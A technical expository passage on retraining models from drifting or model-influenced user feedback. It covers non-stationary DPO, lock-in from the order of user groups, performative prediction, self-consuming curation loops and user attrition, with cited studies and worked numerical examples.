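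The better step size depends on when users receive the updated model. If every response changes the model immediately, the average squared distance between the model and what the current user wants is 0.82 with s = 0.1 and 1.01 with s = 0.01. The larger step does slightly better because it lets the model catch up within each block. But if the developer releases a new model only at the end of a block, each group gets a model fitted to the other group. The squared distance is then 3.18 with the larger step and 1.21 with the smaller one, compared with 1 for a model that stayed at zero. A company that releases models every few hours, as Cursor sometimes does, could similarly train on feedback from one continent's working day and release the result during another's.

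Real responses are also noisy. Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, study gradient steps towards a moving target. Up to a constant factor, they bound the expected squared distance from the target after t steps by

(1 − μη)ᵗ × (initial squared distance) + ησ²/μ + (Δ/(μη))².

Here η is the step size, σ² the variance of the gradient, Δ the distance the target moves per step, and μ the minimum curvature of the loss. The effect of the starting point fades. As the step size increases, the noise term grows and the drift term shrinks, so no step size removes both. The best constant step size is (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3), unless that exceeds a limit set by how sharply the loss curves.

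For example, let μ = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.01. The best step is 0.058, and the noise and drift terms add up to 0.088. A step about six times smaller, 0.01, raises the total to 1.01, while a step about six times larger, 0.35, raises it only to 0.35. When the drift is small compared with the noise, Cutler and colleagues recommend starting with larger steps and reducing them towards the best constant value. Their results apply to strongly convex losses, which have a single lowest point, so a model trained on one may lag behind its users but cannot get stuck in a worse minimum.

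### When the first group fixes the outcome

Neural networks do not have such simple losses. A simple loss that can have two low points is

x⁴/4 − x²/2 − hx,

where h measures how strongly a group pulls the model to the right. Gradient steps stop where the slope, x³ − x − h, is zero.

For a first group with h = −0.5, the slope is zero only at x = −1.19, so the model ends up there wherever it starts. For a later group with h = 0.3, the slope is zero at −0.79, −0.34 and 1.13. The loss is lowest at 1.13, where it is −0.57. It is 0.02 at −0.79 and has a local peak at −0.34. The model moves from −1.19 to −0.79 and stays there however many responses the later group gives. If it had started at zero, the same responses would have taken it to 1.13. The first group's influence is therefore permanent, whereas in the alternating example it faded with every response.

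If the feedback strength h rises above 0.385, the low point on the left disappears, so the model moves to the right and stays there even if h later returns to 0.3. Adding a penalty of 0.08x², which anchors the model to a reference at zero, also removes the low point, and the model settles at 1.06. An anchor that moved with the model would leave it at the low point on the left.

The example shows that the order of groups alone can leave training at a poor outcome, even when nobody makes a mistake. This is not evidence that large models behave the same way. With one parameter, training can reach the better point only by crossing the ridge, but a model with billions of parameters may have a way around it, as the free policy did in the answer-length example.

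Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, prove that in an idealised case the order of the data sources does not affect the final model. The developer trains with DPO or a similar method on one source after another. Each stage uses the latest model as its reference and continues until the loss reaches its minimum, which the proof assumes is unique. Each source then adds a fixed amount to the log odds of one answer over another, so the total is the same in any order.

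The result can still be wrong for the newest group. For example, if 90% of the first group and 30% of the second prefer A, β = 1, and the starting model gives A and B equal probability, then the first group adds 2.20 to the log odds of A and the second adds −0.85, for a total of 1.35. The model therefore gives A 79% of the time, although 70% of the newest group prefer B. This happens because the moving reference carries the first group's preferences forward, not because the model is stuck. Training on the second group from the original reference would have given log odds of −0.85.

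Real training stops short of the exact minimum, so Tamine and colleagues also tested the claim on four language model families, using IPO and nine data sources. Changing the order of the sources altered the models' preferences at most twice as much as retraining with a different random seed. But the nine sources all came from UltraFeedback and differed in where their prompts originated, so they may have conflicted much less than opposed user groups would.

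Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used objectives that do conflict. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and then on its harmlessness comparisons. Harmlessness training reduced the margin by which the model favoured helpful answers, relative to the original model, by 68.8%. When they reversed the order, helpfulness training reduced the harmlessness margin by 23.6%.

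These figures measure forgetting between stages, but the final models were much more alike. The figures also measure how often the model favoured the chosen answer more than the original model had, so 50% means no overall change. Training on harmlessness first gave 61.4% for harmlessness and 57.8% for helpfulness, while the opposite order gave 59.7% and 55.4%. Across all four pairs of objectives, the final figures for the two orders differed by at most 3.8 percentage points. When the objectives were compatible, the second stage improved the first objective further. These results are evidence against strong lock-in, but the evidence is limited because the experiments had only two stages and used one random seed.

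A model's training history can also affect how it responds to later training, even when it has little effect on current behaviour. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took copies of a 1-billion-parameter model and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the amount already used to train it. After identical fine-tuning, a copy trained last on web text and one trained last on safety text differed by about one point in instruction following, refusals and general ability. The same DPO training then lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and 24.0 in the safety copy. The safety text had this effect only when it came last. The study varied text, not user groups, but its result suggests that tests of current behaviour may not predict how a model will respond to the next group's feedback.

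### Non-stationary DPO

Ordinary DPO treats a year-old comparison and yesterday's as equally good evidence. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose non-stationary DPO, which allows the reward in the Bradley-Terry model to depend on time:

P(A over B at time t) = σ(r(A, t) − r(B, t)).

To learn the reward at the present time T, the method multiplies the loss on a comparison from time t by γ^(T − t − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. The most recent data, from time T − 1, has a weight of 1, and at γ = 0.95 the weight halves about every 13.5 time steps. For a single pair, the reward gap settles at the log odds of the weighted preference rate. If the months when 90% and then 30% preferred A supply equal amounts of data, γ = 0.5 gives a weighted rate of (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3) / 1.5 = 50%, so the gap is zero.

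Son and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward the trained policy loses compared with the best policy for current preferences. A heavier discount reduces the error from outdated preferences but increases the error from having too little data. They balance the two with γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where B is a limit on total drift and d is the number of features the policy uses. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound is then proportional to d and to the square root of B, and inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of comparisons. More comparisons therefore lower the bound if B stays fixed, but if preferences drift at a steady rate, collecting data over a longer period also increases B, and the bound rises.

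The proof covers policies whose scores are linear in fixed features. It also requires data from every time step and a known limit on total drift, which a developer would have to guess. In the simulation the drift was known, and the formula gives γ of about 0.94. Accuracy stayed above 80% for values of γ from 0.5 to 0.97, so the choice did not need to be precise.

They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three datasets, each spread over 100 time steps, and measured how often it ranked held-out pairs according to the latest preferences.

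- **Opinions by country.** They used survey answers on global issues and moved the preferences gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. Non-stationary DPO reached more than 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for methods that ignored time. Adding the time step to the prompt made no meaningful difference.
- **UltraFeedback.** One reward model, PairRM, labelled the early data and another, ArmoRM, labelled the rest, with the switch at step 51, 66 or 81. The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed from 50% to 100%.
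- **Helpfulness and safety.** Labels for Anthropic's harmlessness prompts switched from ArmoRM's helpfulness score to its safety score. When the change was gradual, non-stationary DPO was more than 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO.

With abrupt switches, non-stationary DPO's advantage over ordinary DPO reached about 20 points when the change was recent and affected most pairs. The researchers describe the two methods as performing about equally when the change affected 70% of pairs or fewer. Non-stationary DPO also matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift.

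All of this drift was simulated. The survey answers came from real people in different countries, but no population changed its opinions. In the other two datasets, the researchers created the change by switching reward models or scores. For the helpfulness and safety data, they also set γ using the known date of the switch. The experiments show that discounting works when labels reverse on a large scale over time, but they don't measure how often real users' preferences change that much. The researchers tested only the ranking of prepared answers, not the quality of new ones.

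### Windows, restarts, replay and merging

The two months with rates of 90% and 30% show what different treatments of old data do to a contested pair:

| Treatment of the first month | Weighted rate for A | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Pool both months equally | 60% | 0.41 |
| Discount it by half | 50% | 0 |
| Replay it as 1% of the training data | 30.6% | −0.82 |
| Drop it | 30% | −0.85 |

A sliding window drops all data older than a chosen age. In Son and colleagues' simulation, preferences were constant for the last 33 steps, and a window of 33 eventually did as well as discounting. A window of 10 learned more slowly, and windows longer than 33 lost accuracy as they included conflicting data. With real users, nobody would know the right window length.

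*Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows that even with the best window, a system can lose a lot of reward. In a bandit problem, the system repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Old evidence slows its response to change. An option that has earned 0 twenty times must earn 1 twenty times before its average reaches 0.5. A short window limits this inertia but forces the system to keep relearning what it knew.

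Mendelson and Tadmor prove that the worst-case loss of sliding-window UCB, a standard window method, grows at least as fast as T^(2/3) over T choices, whatever the window length, even if rewards change at most once. Other methods achieve roughly T^(1/2). For a million choices, these rates give losses of 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) had found windows and discounting nearly optimal after abrupt changes. The results are compatible because the earlier analysis holds the difference between options fixed, while Mendelson and Tadmor allow it to be very small.

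Restarting discards what the system has learned and begins again. *A Simple Approach for Non-stationary Linear Bandits* (2021) finds that restarting at regular intervals gives the same guarantee as a sliding window and takes less computation. *DARLING* (2026) explains that windows and discounts must match the speed of change, which is unknown, and that developers usually schedule restarts using an assumed amount of drift. Developers can instead restart when a test detects a change.

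Dropping old data with a window does not free a language model that is already stuck at a suboptimal point, but restarting training can. In the example with two low points, a model at −1.19 still stops at −0.79 when it trains only on the later group's data, while a model restarted from zero reaches 1.13. Non-stationary DPO avoids this problem because it starts from the same fine-tuned model whatever the discount. Continuing from the latest model saves computation, but the model can stay stuck.

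Replay mixes some old data into new training. *COPR* (2023), a method for learning a series of preference tasks, replays 1% of earlier data. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024), 1% replay reduced forgetting significantly, but a switch from English to German needed more replay than a switch to similar English text. *Replay on Demand* (2026) replays more data from the sources that a model is forgetting fastest. Replay may also work without stored data. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a tiny model learned four tasks with digits in turn, and replaying examples it had generated itself eliminated forgetting.

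Most of this evidence concerns skills that can coexist, such as English and German, or sorting and addition. Replay works well when users' requests change, because the old labels are still correct. When the old and new groups disagree about which of two responses is better, 1% replay barely changes the result, and a large share restores the old group's preference, which is a mistake if people have changed their minds.

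In iterative DPO, each round normally uses the previous round's model as its reference. In Tamine and colleagues' idealised case, labels that favour A by 9 to 1 would raise the policy's odds of choosing A to 81 to 1 after two rounds and 729 to 1 after three, so a moving reference can overshoot even with a stable population. *TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) instead builds the reference by merging the parameters of models from different rounds.

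Fu and Xue trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds. A reward model labelled each round's new answers, and 10% of the labels were reversed at random. With ordinary iterative DPO, the win rate over the starting model rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, then fell to 59.7% in the third round. Using an equal average of earlier models as the reference model raised the third-round win rate to 63.7%. Choosing the weights to fit the recorded preferences, with a penalty for relying on one model, raised it to 68.4%. Without reversed labels, ordinary iterative DPO kept improving and reached 63.9%, while the weighted reference reached 70.8%.

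These experiments tested random errors, not drift. In the alternating example, averaging the models from the ends of two successive blocks would give zero, a fair compromise if both groups keep returning. After a lasting change, averaging would hinder the model's adaptation to the new group. Merging would not necessarily free a stuck model either. Averaging −1.19 with the original model at zero gives −0.60, and training on the later group's data from there leads back to −0.79.

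### Should the newest users come first?

Son and colleagues assume that present preferences matter most, but acknowledge that future users will then use a model fitted to past preferences. Developers need to know who will use the next model, and the latest respondents are only one indication of who that will be.

Suppose the latest group wants x = +1, and the next users will want the same with probability p and −1 otherwise. The expected squared distance is

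p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)(1 + x)²,

which is smallest at x = 2p − 1. If p is 0.9, the model should be at 0.8, close to the latest group's preference. If p is 0.5, it should stay at zero. If the groups strictly alternate, p is 0 and the best model is at −1, the opposite of what the latest users wanted. A discount that always favours recent data cannot produce that answer, but a developer who had noted which group was due next could.

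Even when only the newest users matter, old data can give a better estimate of their preferences than new data. Suppose 90% of 5,000 old responses favour A, the true rate is now 88%, and the developer has 50 new responses. The typical error is 4.6 percentage points using only the new responses, but about 2 using all of them. Dropping the old data makes sense only when preferences have changed by more than the error in the new estimate.

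Often only some users change their preferences. *PEARL* (2026) simulates this partial drift. Over three rounds of training in one test, 75% of users changed their preferences, and every method's average reward fell sharply. Discounting all old data by age would also reduce the weight of valid evidence about the 25% who had not changed. A developer who records who gave each response can discount old responses only from people whose answers have changed.

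If the old and new groups both still use the product, favouring the newcomers is a choice about whose preferences count, and the date of a response does not justify it. If the system can tell the groups apart, it can answer each one separately, which also avoids moving a shared model back and forth. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, argue more broadly for adjusting models while they run. They argue that changing the weights is the slowest form of correction and cannot account in advance for every user and situation.

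## Users who respond to the model: stable points of retraining

The drift described so far would have happened whatever model the developer had released. But users also change because of the model. People who find a chatbot good at tax forms, for example, may bring it more tax forms. The current model therefore affects the feedback used to train the next one.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish such self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones, as when a forecast that a patient will return to hospital leads to follow-up care that prevents the return. Most of this theory concerns predictions about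 loans, health or traffic. It is also relevant to reward models, because training a policy on them changes the answers people see.

### The stable model and the optimal model

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, D(θ) for the data people produce once the developer deploys that model, and ℓ(z; θ) for the model's loss on one piece of data z. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk as

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

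An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Finding it means comparing each model on the data that it would itself produce. A model θ* is stable if it minimises

average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ*).

Here the data stay fixed while θ varies. Retraining then leaves the model unchanged, as in the earlier answer-length example, even if another model would have done better on the data produced by its own use.

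Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with coins of two kinds, x = 1 and x = −1. A model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θx. The forecast also shifts the coin, so the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. Retraining with squared loss replaces θ with μ + εθ, which leaves θ unchanged only at

stable θ = μ / (1 − ε).

The performative risk works out at 1/4 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at

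optimal θ = μ / (1 − 2ε).

With μ = ε = 0.2, the stable value is 0.25 and the optimal value is 0.33. For coins with x = 1, the stable model forecasts a 75% chance of heads, and 75% of tosses come up heads. The optimal model forecasts an 83% chance, but only 77% come up heads. Its loss is still lower (0.183 against 0.188) because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more predictable. A reward model could likewise lower its performative risk by making users more predictable instead of more satisfied, so the optimal model in this theory is not always the best one for users.

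### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, from any starting point, if

ε < γ / L.

The sensitivity ε limits how strongly people respond to a change in the model. If two models' parameters are a distance δ apart, the data people produce in response to them are at most εδ apart, measured by how far data points would have to move on average to turn one set into the other. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change, so a loss with a high γ rises quickly away from its lowest point. The smoothness constant L limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change with the data or the parameters.

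The condition works because it makes retraining bring any two models closer together. Suppose two models start a distance δ apart. Their data differ by at most εδ, so the gradients differ by at most Lεδ. With curvature γ, that difference moves the lowest point of the loss by at most Lεδ/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εL/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold.

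When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If the loss has no minimum curvature, even a very weak response can keep it from settling. Suppose θ lies between −1 and 1, the loss is zθ, and people respond with z = εθ, where ε is positive. If θ is positive, so is z, and retraining moves θ to −1, where the loss on the new data is lowest. The next round's data are negative, so retraining moves θ to 1, and the cycle repeats. Perdomo and colleagues also construct failures for losses whose gradients change too abruptly and for responses at or above the limit γ/L. These are worst cases, and some systems that don't meet the condition do converge.

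This condition is hard to meet. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that the logistic loss, which reward models use, has no minimum curvature unless the developer adds a penalty. The losses of large neural networks are not even convex in their parameters, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a deployed language model.

There can be no stable model if people's behaviour changes suddenly as the model changes. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, and the loss is (z − θ)², where z is people's response. They respond with 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and with 1 if it is lower. A model at 1 gets the response 0, so retraining moves it to 0. There it gets the response 1, so retraining moves it back, and the cycle repeats forever with a loss of 1 each time. The best model is θ = 1/2, with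 a loss of 0.25, but retraining would immediately move it to 0. The users in the earlier example who tire of each answer length could cause the same swings. Farina and Perdomo give a real case of a sudden response. Schools in Wisconsin offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff, and the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

### Retraining that makes a model steadily worse

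Retraining may converge to a bad model. Suppose θ, between 0 and 1, measures how much in-depth help a chatbot gives, and z measures how much use people can make of it. The help is worth zθ to them and takes θ²/2 in reading time, so the loss is θ²/2 − zθ. People who get more in-depth help learn to use it, so z = 0.8θ. Both γ and L equal 1 and ε is 0.8, so the convergence condition holds.

The model starts at θ = 1, where people can use 0.8 units of help and gain 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If people kept responding this way, the best setting would be θ = 0.8, with a gain of 0.32. But after the developer switches to it, people lose some of their skill, z falls to 0.64, and the gain drops to 0.19. The next round lowers θ to 0.64 and the gain to 0.12. Retraining thus moves the model from the best setting in the range, θ = 1, towards the worst, θ = 0, a stable point where people gain nothing.

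In each round, a short trial would have favoured the new model, because the loss in skill would not have appeared yet. The one-week comparisons that Meta's researchers ran before releasing their chat models could miss such an effect if it took longer to develop.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Kε/γ, where K is the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data. A weak response therefore keeps the two close together. In the chatbot example, K is 1 and the limit is 1.6, more than the whole range of θ, so it doesn't rule out any distance between them. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier work that also found cases in which the stable model has the highest possible performative risk. They consider it especially important for future research to find out when stable models are also optimal.

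### A signal that does not depend on the model

The convergence condition covers only models with limited influence on their data. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) allows the influence to be strong but assumes that part of people's response does not depend on the model. For example, the time people spend watching a video may depend partly on its quality, which is the stable signal, and partly on the platform's prediction, because the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently.

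Suppose the average response to an item is a × signal + b × current prediction. The developer fits the next predictor by minimising the squared error plus a penalty of d times the squared prediction. For an average response m, this sum is lowest at m / (1 + d), so

next prediction = (a × signal + b × current prediction) / (1 + d).

The prediction stops changing when it equals a / (1 + d − b) times the signal. Each round multiplies the prediction's distance from that point by b / (1 + d), so retraining converges only if b is between −(1 + d) and 1 + d.

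With a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and no penalty, the model's influence is much stronger than the signal's. Predictions still settle, at 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 times the signal. The scale is wrong, but the ranking is right because every item has the same multiplier. Errors in the first model also disappear, but slowly. Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and video B a quality of 0.5, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 5 for B. The predictions approach 2 and 1, and A overtakes B in round 18.

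If b rises to 1.2, each round increases the distance from the stable point by 20% and the predictions diverge. A penalty of d = 0.5 reduces the factor to 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8, and the predictions settle at 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 times the signal. Developers usually add such penalties to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its data, but here the penalty limits the model's influence on its own future data. It also helps when people react against the prediction. At b = −1.2 with no penalty, the predictions swing more and more widely around the stable point, but with d = 0.5 the swings die out.

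If only the ranking matters, developers can instead rescale the whole predictor to a fixed size after every round. Hardt proves that this leads to the correct ranking for any positive b, as long as b is the same for every item and the first predictor is not the exact opposite of the signal. A larger b makes convergence slower. Hardt also shows that the unpenalised formula applies to logistic loss if a, b and the signal determine the log odds of a yes-or-no response, such as whether a user gives a thumbs-up.

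The result weakens when the strength of the feedback varies between items, because each item then has its own multiplier and the predictions may not rank items in the order of the signal. Suppose answer A has a signal of 1 and answer B a signal of 0.5, with a = 0.2 for both. Seeing B makes people want much more of it, so b is 0.8 for B but only 0.2 for A. Without a penalty, A settles at 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and B at 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5, so the answer with half the signal ranks first. A penalty of d = 1 reverses the order, with A at 0.11 and B at 0.08. Any penalty above 0.4 would reverse it in this example, but a developer needs to know both values of b to calculate this threshold.

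A developer can estimate b by comparing the predictions of successive models. At b = 1.2 and d = 0.5, a prediction that starts at 0 for an item with a signal of 1 moves to 0.133 and then to 0.240. The second change is 0.8 times the first, and multiplying this ratio by 1 + d gives b = 1.2. The same calculation works for each item if the predictions are precise and nothing else changes between rounds.

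Retraining also recovers the stable signal whether or not that signal is good. If labellers share errors that don't depend on what the current model does, retraining recovers those errors too.

### Users who remember earlier models

The theory so far assumes that people respond only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) lets the response depend on people's earlier state as well. A stable outcome then requires that people's behaviour stay the same while the developer keeps the model in place, and that the model be the best one for that behaviour.

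Retraining converges to such a pair if ε(1 + L/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the response both to a change in the model and to a change in people's earlier state. For squared loss in one dimension, L equals γ, so ε must be below 1/2 instead of below 1. In the example that Brown and colleagues give, the next response is

1 + ε × last response + ε × current model,

and retraining sets the model equal to the last response. Each new model is therefore 1 + 2ε times the one before. At ε = 0.4 the models settle at 5, but at ε = 0.6 each change is 20% larger than the last and they never settle. Without memory, a response of 1 + 0.6 × current model would have settled at 2.5.

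The developer could wait for people's behaviour to settle before each retraining. At ε = 0.6 this would make things worse, because people's full response to a change in the model is 1.5 times as large as the change. Waiting helps more when some groups take longer to react. Brown and colleagues analyse a population in which one group reacts to the current model, another to the previous one, and so on. Retraining then converges under the original condition, whether the developer retrains every round or waits until all the groups have caught up.

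They simulated loan applicants in three such groups, who changed their financial details to look more creditworthy. With weak and moderate responses, the model settled after fewer retrainings when the bank waited, but in less time overall when the bank retrained every round. With moderate responses, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds when the bank retrained every round, and 2.09% more when it waited. Waiting therefore did little to reduce the advantage of people who learned about each new model early.

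### Settling on a mixture of models

When people respond too strongly for the convergence condition to hold, a single stable model may not exist. Even if one does, finding it can be hard. Farina and Perdomo report a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the task is PPAD-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient method for that problem.

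Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by allowing a mixture of models. Their result uses regret, the total loss of the models the developer deployed minus the total loss the best single model would have had on the same data. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero, whatever data arrive. They prove that if a developer trains with any such algorithm and then picks at random among all the models it produced, the mixture becomes stable, meaning that no single model would have a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture produces.

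The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, because a no-regret guarantee holds even if an opponent chooses each round's data after seeing the model. The only remaining difference, between the recorded responses and the average response to each model, averages out over many rounds. For convex losses, gradient descent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret algorithm, and the remaining advantage of the best single model shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds.

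In the example where retraining alternates between 1 and 0, the developer could retrain on all the data so far instead of only the latest round. Starting from 1, the models are then 1, 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, and they approach the optimum of 1/2. Pooling old and new data keeps the models from alternating forever in this example, though it can make a model lag behind when users' preferences drift.

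The result extends to people who remember earlier models, and to several companies whose models influence the same users, if every company uses a no-regret algorithm. But regret compares models only on data that the deployed models produced, not on the better data that another model might have produced. In the earlier example, a chatbot that never gives in-depth help has no regret, although its users would be better off with the model that retraining abandoned. The standard no-regret guarantees require convex losses, so they do not generally apply to neural networks.

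### Labels for only part of the population

When a model determines whose responses the developer sees, retraining can go wrong even if nobody's behaviour depends on the model. For example, a bank only learns whether applicants repay if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies retraining when labels are missing in this way.

In the paper's example, 90% of a bank's loan applicants have x = −1 and 10% have x = 1, and all of them would repay. The model predicts repayment with probability σ(θx), where θ lies between 0 and some maximum, and the bank lends if θx is at least 0. If the bank could see everyone's outcome, training would set θ to 0 and the bank would lend to everyone. But with any θ above 0, the bank rejects all applicants with x = −1. It then sees only borrowers with x = 1, who all repay, so retraining raises θ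 to its maximum, as far from the best value as the range allows. More data on borrowers would not correct this. If the maximum is 5, the model gives the rejected 90% a 0.7% chance of repaying, although all of them would repay.

Similarly, if a chatbot stops giving long answers to beginners, its developer can't learn from new feedback that beginners would have liked them.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose replacing each missing label with a range. If applicants with similar details have similar repayment rates, the borrowers whose outcomes the bank knows limit how high or low a rejected applicant's rate can be. Training then minimises an upper limit on the average loss over that range. Under the convergence condition, they prove that this keeps the model within a fixed distance of the one that complete labels would have produced, but not that the model settles at one point. The distance is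 smaller when the bank rejects fewer people or can narrow the ranges.

The researchers tested the method on simulated lending with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. The ranges narrowed to a width of about 0.08, and the method ended closer to the stable model for complete labels than training on borrowers alone or any other method they tried. For this test, they gave the method the rate at which repayment changes between similar applicants. An error of up to 50% in that number barely affected the loss. In practice, a bank cannot estimate the number from accepted applicants alone, so the researchers also estimated it by accepting a small set of applicants at random. A chatbot developer could do much the same by occasionally giving users answers that the current model rates as unpromising.

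### Retraining on outputs that people choose

Developers can also train a model directly on its own outputs. Hardt first considers the case without human selection, in which each round's training text is a mixture of fresh human text and text from the current model. With 10% human text, each round removes a tenth of the model's remaining difference from human writing, so about a tenth of the original difference remains after 22 rounds. If the developer also keeps all earlier text in the training data, halving the difference takes, in the long run, about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. These results assume unlimited data and a perfect fit in every round.

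People's choices about which outputs to keep also push the model in a particular direction. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) analyses a loop in which the model produces K candidates and a person picks one. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to the exponential of its value, which combines a shared reward with individual variation. The next model is trained to imitate the chosen outputs. A fixed share α of its training data can also come from a reference anchor, such as an earlier model or another trusted source.

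The analysis covers four regimes:

| Candidates shown | No anchor | With an anchor |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number, K | Converges, but a small change in rewards can change the result completely | Converges and resists small changes if α is above (K − 1)/K |
| An unlimited number | Converges, but a small change in rewards can change the result completely | Converges and resists small changes under weaker conditions on α |

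With a limited number of candidates, the threshold for α, the share of training data that comes from the fixed source, is 50% when people see two candidates, 75% when they see four and 90% when they see ten. Choosing among K candidates can make the difference between two models up to K times as large, while the anchor multiplies it by 1 − α, so the difference is certain to shrink only if K(1 − α) is below 1. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether smaller anchors also work. This matters in practice because few developers would want to take 90% of their training data from a fixed source.

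Without an anchor, the model ends up giving only the outputs with the highest average exponential value. If two outputs are almost equally good, a tiny change in their rewards can reverse their order, so that the final model gives only the other one. This may take a long time, since with unlimited candidates and a reward difference of 0.01, two outputs that start with equal shares take about 460 rounds to reach a ratio of 100 to 1. An anchor prevents the reversal. With two candidates and α = 0.6, changing every reward by up to 0.1 moves at most 10% of the model's probability between outputs, however long training runs.

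The number of candidates can also change whose preferences win. Suppose everyone values output x at 1, while 10% of people value y at 4 and the rest value it at 0. When people see one of each, x wins

0.1 × σ(1 − 4) + 0.9 × σ(1 − 0) = 0.66, or about 66% of choices.

If the model starts with equal shares and shows two candidates at a time, the share of x rises to 58%, 66% and 73% over the next three rounds. The model eventually produces only x, which most people prefer and has the higher average value (1, compared with 0.4).

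With very many candidates, the average exponential value decides the outcome. For x it is exp(1), or 2.72. For y it is

0.1 × exp(4) + 0.9 × exp(0) = 6.36.

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of y by 6.36 / 2.72, or 2.34. From equal shares, y rises to 70%, 85% and 93% in three rounds and eventually approaches 100%, because the exponential gives a few people's enthusiasm enormous weight. Zhao and colleagues' theorems for a limited number of candidates do not cover this example, since they require individual tastes to vary in the same way for every output. But their formula shows that a rare y becomes rarer with up to nine candidates and more common with ten or more.

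The takeover also depends on drawing individual variation separately for each candidate, as if a different person had valued each one. If one person judges the whole set, an enthusiast can choose only one output. With very many candidates, y then settles at about 11% of outputs, close to the minority's share of the population. A developer who shows people large sets of candidates needs to know which case applies before predicting what the model will learn.

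An anchor makes one group's preferred output less dominant but does not determine which group's output dominates. If the reference gives x and y equally often and supplies 10% of the data, y settles at 92% of the model's outputs in the version with separate valuations. If the reference supplies half the data, y settles at 66%. Both results assume that the 90% of people who prefer x keep using a model that mostly gives them y.

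## Users who leave, and training for the worst-served group

People who dislike a model's responses may stop using it. They then send no more feedback, so their preferences count less in training the next model. The model can also look better after they leave, because most of the remaining feedback comes from people it suits.

### How equal treatment breaks down

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe this loop with a few equations. Users belong to groups, and a user's loss measures how badly the model serves them. For each group, let λ be the expected number of users this round, R their average loss and b the number of newcomers who join each round. The function ν(R) gives the fraction of users who stay, and it falls as R rises. In the next round the group has

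next λ = λ × ν(R) + b

users. Its share of the data, α, is its number of users divided by the total. The developer then trains a new model to minimise the average loss over everyone still present, so a group that has shrunk counts for less.

Suppose one group of users wants x = −1 and another wants x = +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between x and what they want. Both groups gain newcomers at the same rate. If the groups are the same size, the average loss is lowest at x = 0, where every user has a loss of 1. If the fraction of users who stay each round is ν(R) = exp(−R), where R is their loss, then 37% of each group stays and newcomers replace the rest, so the groups remain equal.

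This balance does not survive a small disturbance. Let the shares be (1 + m)/2 for the +1 group and (1 − m)/2 for the other. The lowest average loss is now at x = m. The larger group's loss falls to about 1 − 2m and the smaller group's rises to about 1 + 2m, so more of the larger group stay. For small m, the imbalance in the next round is

3 × exp(−1) × m = 1.10m.

It therefore grows by about 10% a round. If the split starts at 55 to 45, the larger group makes up three quarters of the users after about 19 rounds. The model is then at 0.5, and the smaller group's loss has risen from 1 to 2.25. But the average loss over the remaining users has fallen from 1 to 0.75, so the developer sees an improvement. In the long run the model approaches +1, where fewer than 2% of the smaller group's users stay from one round to the next.

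Hashimoto and colleagues give a general test for K groups of equal size with equal losses. Treating them equally is unstable if

ρ > K × (1 − ν) / (−ν′),

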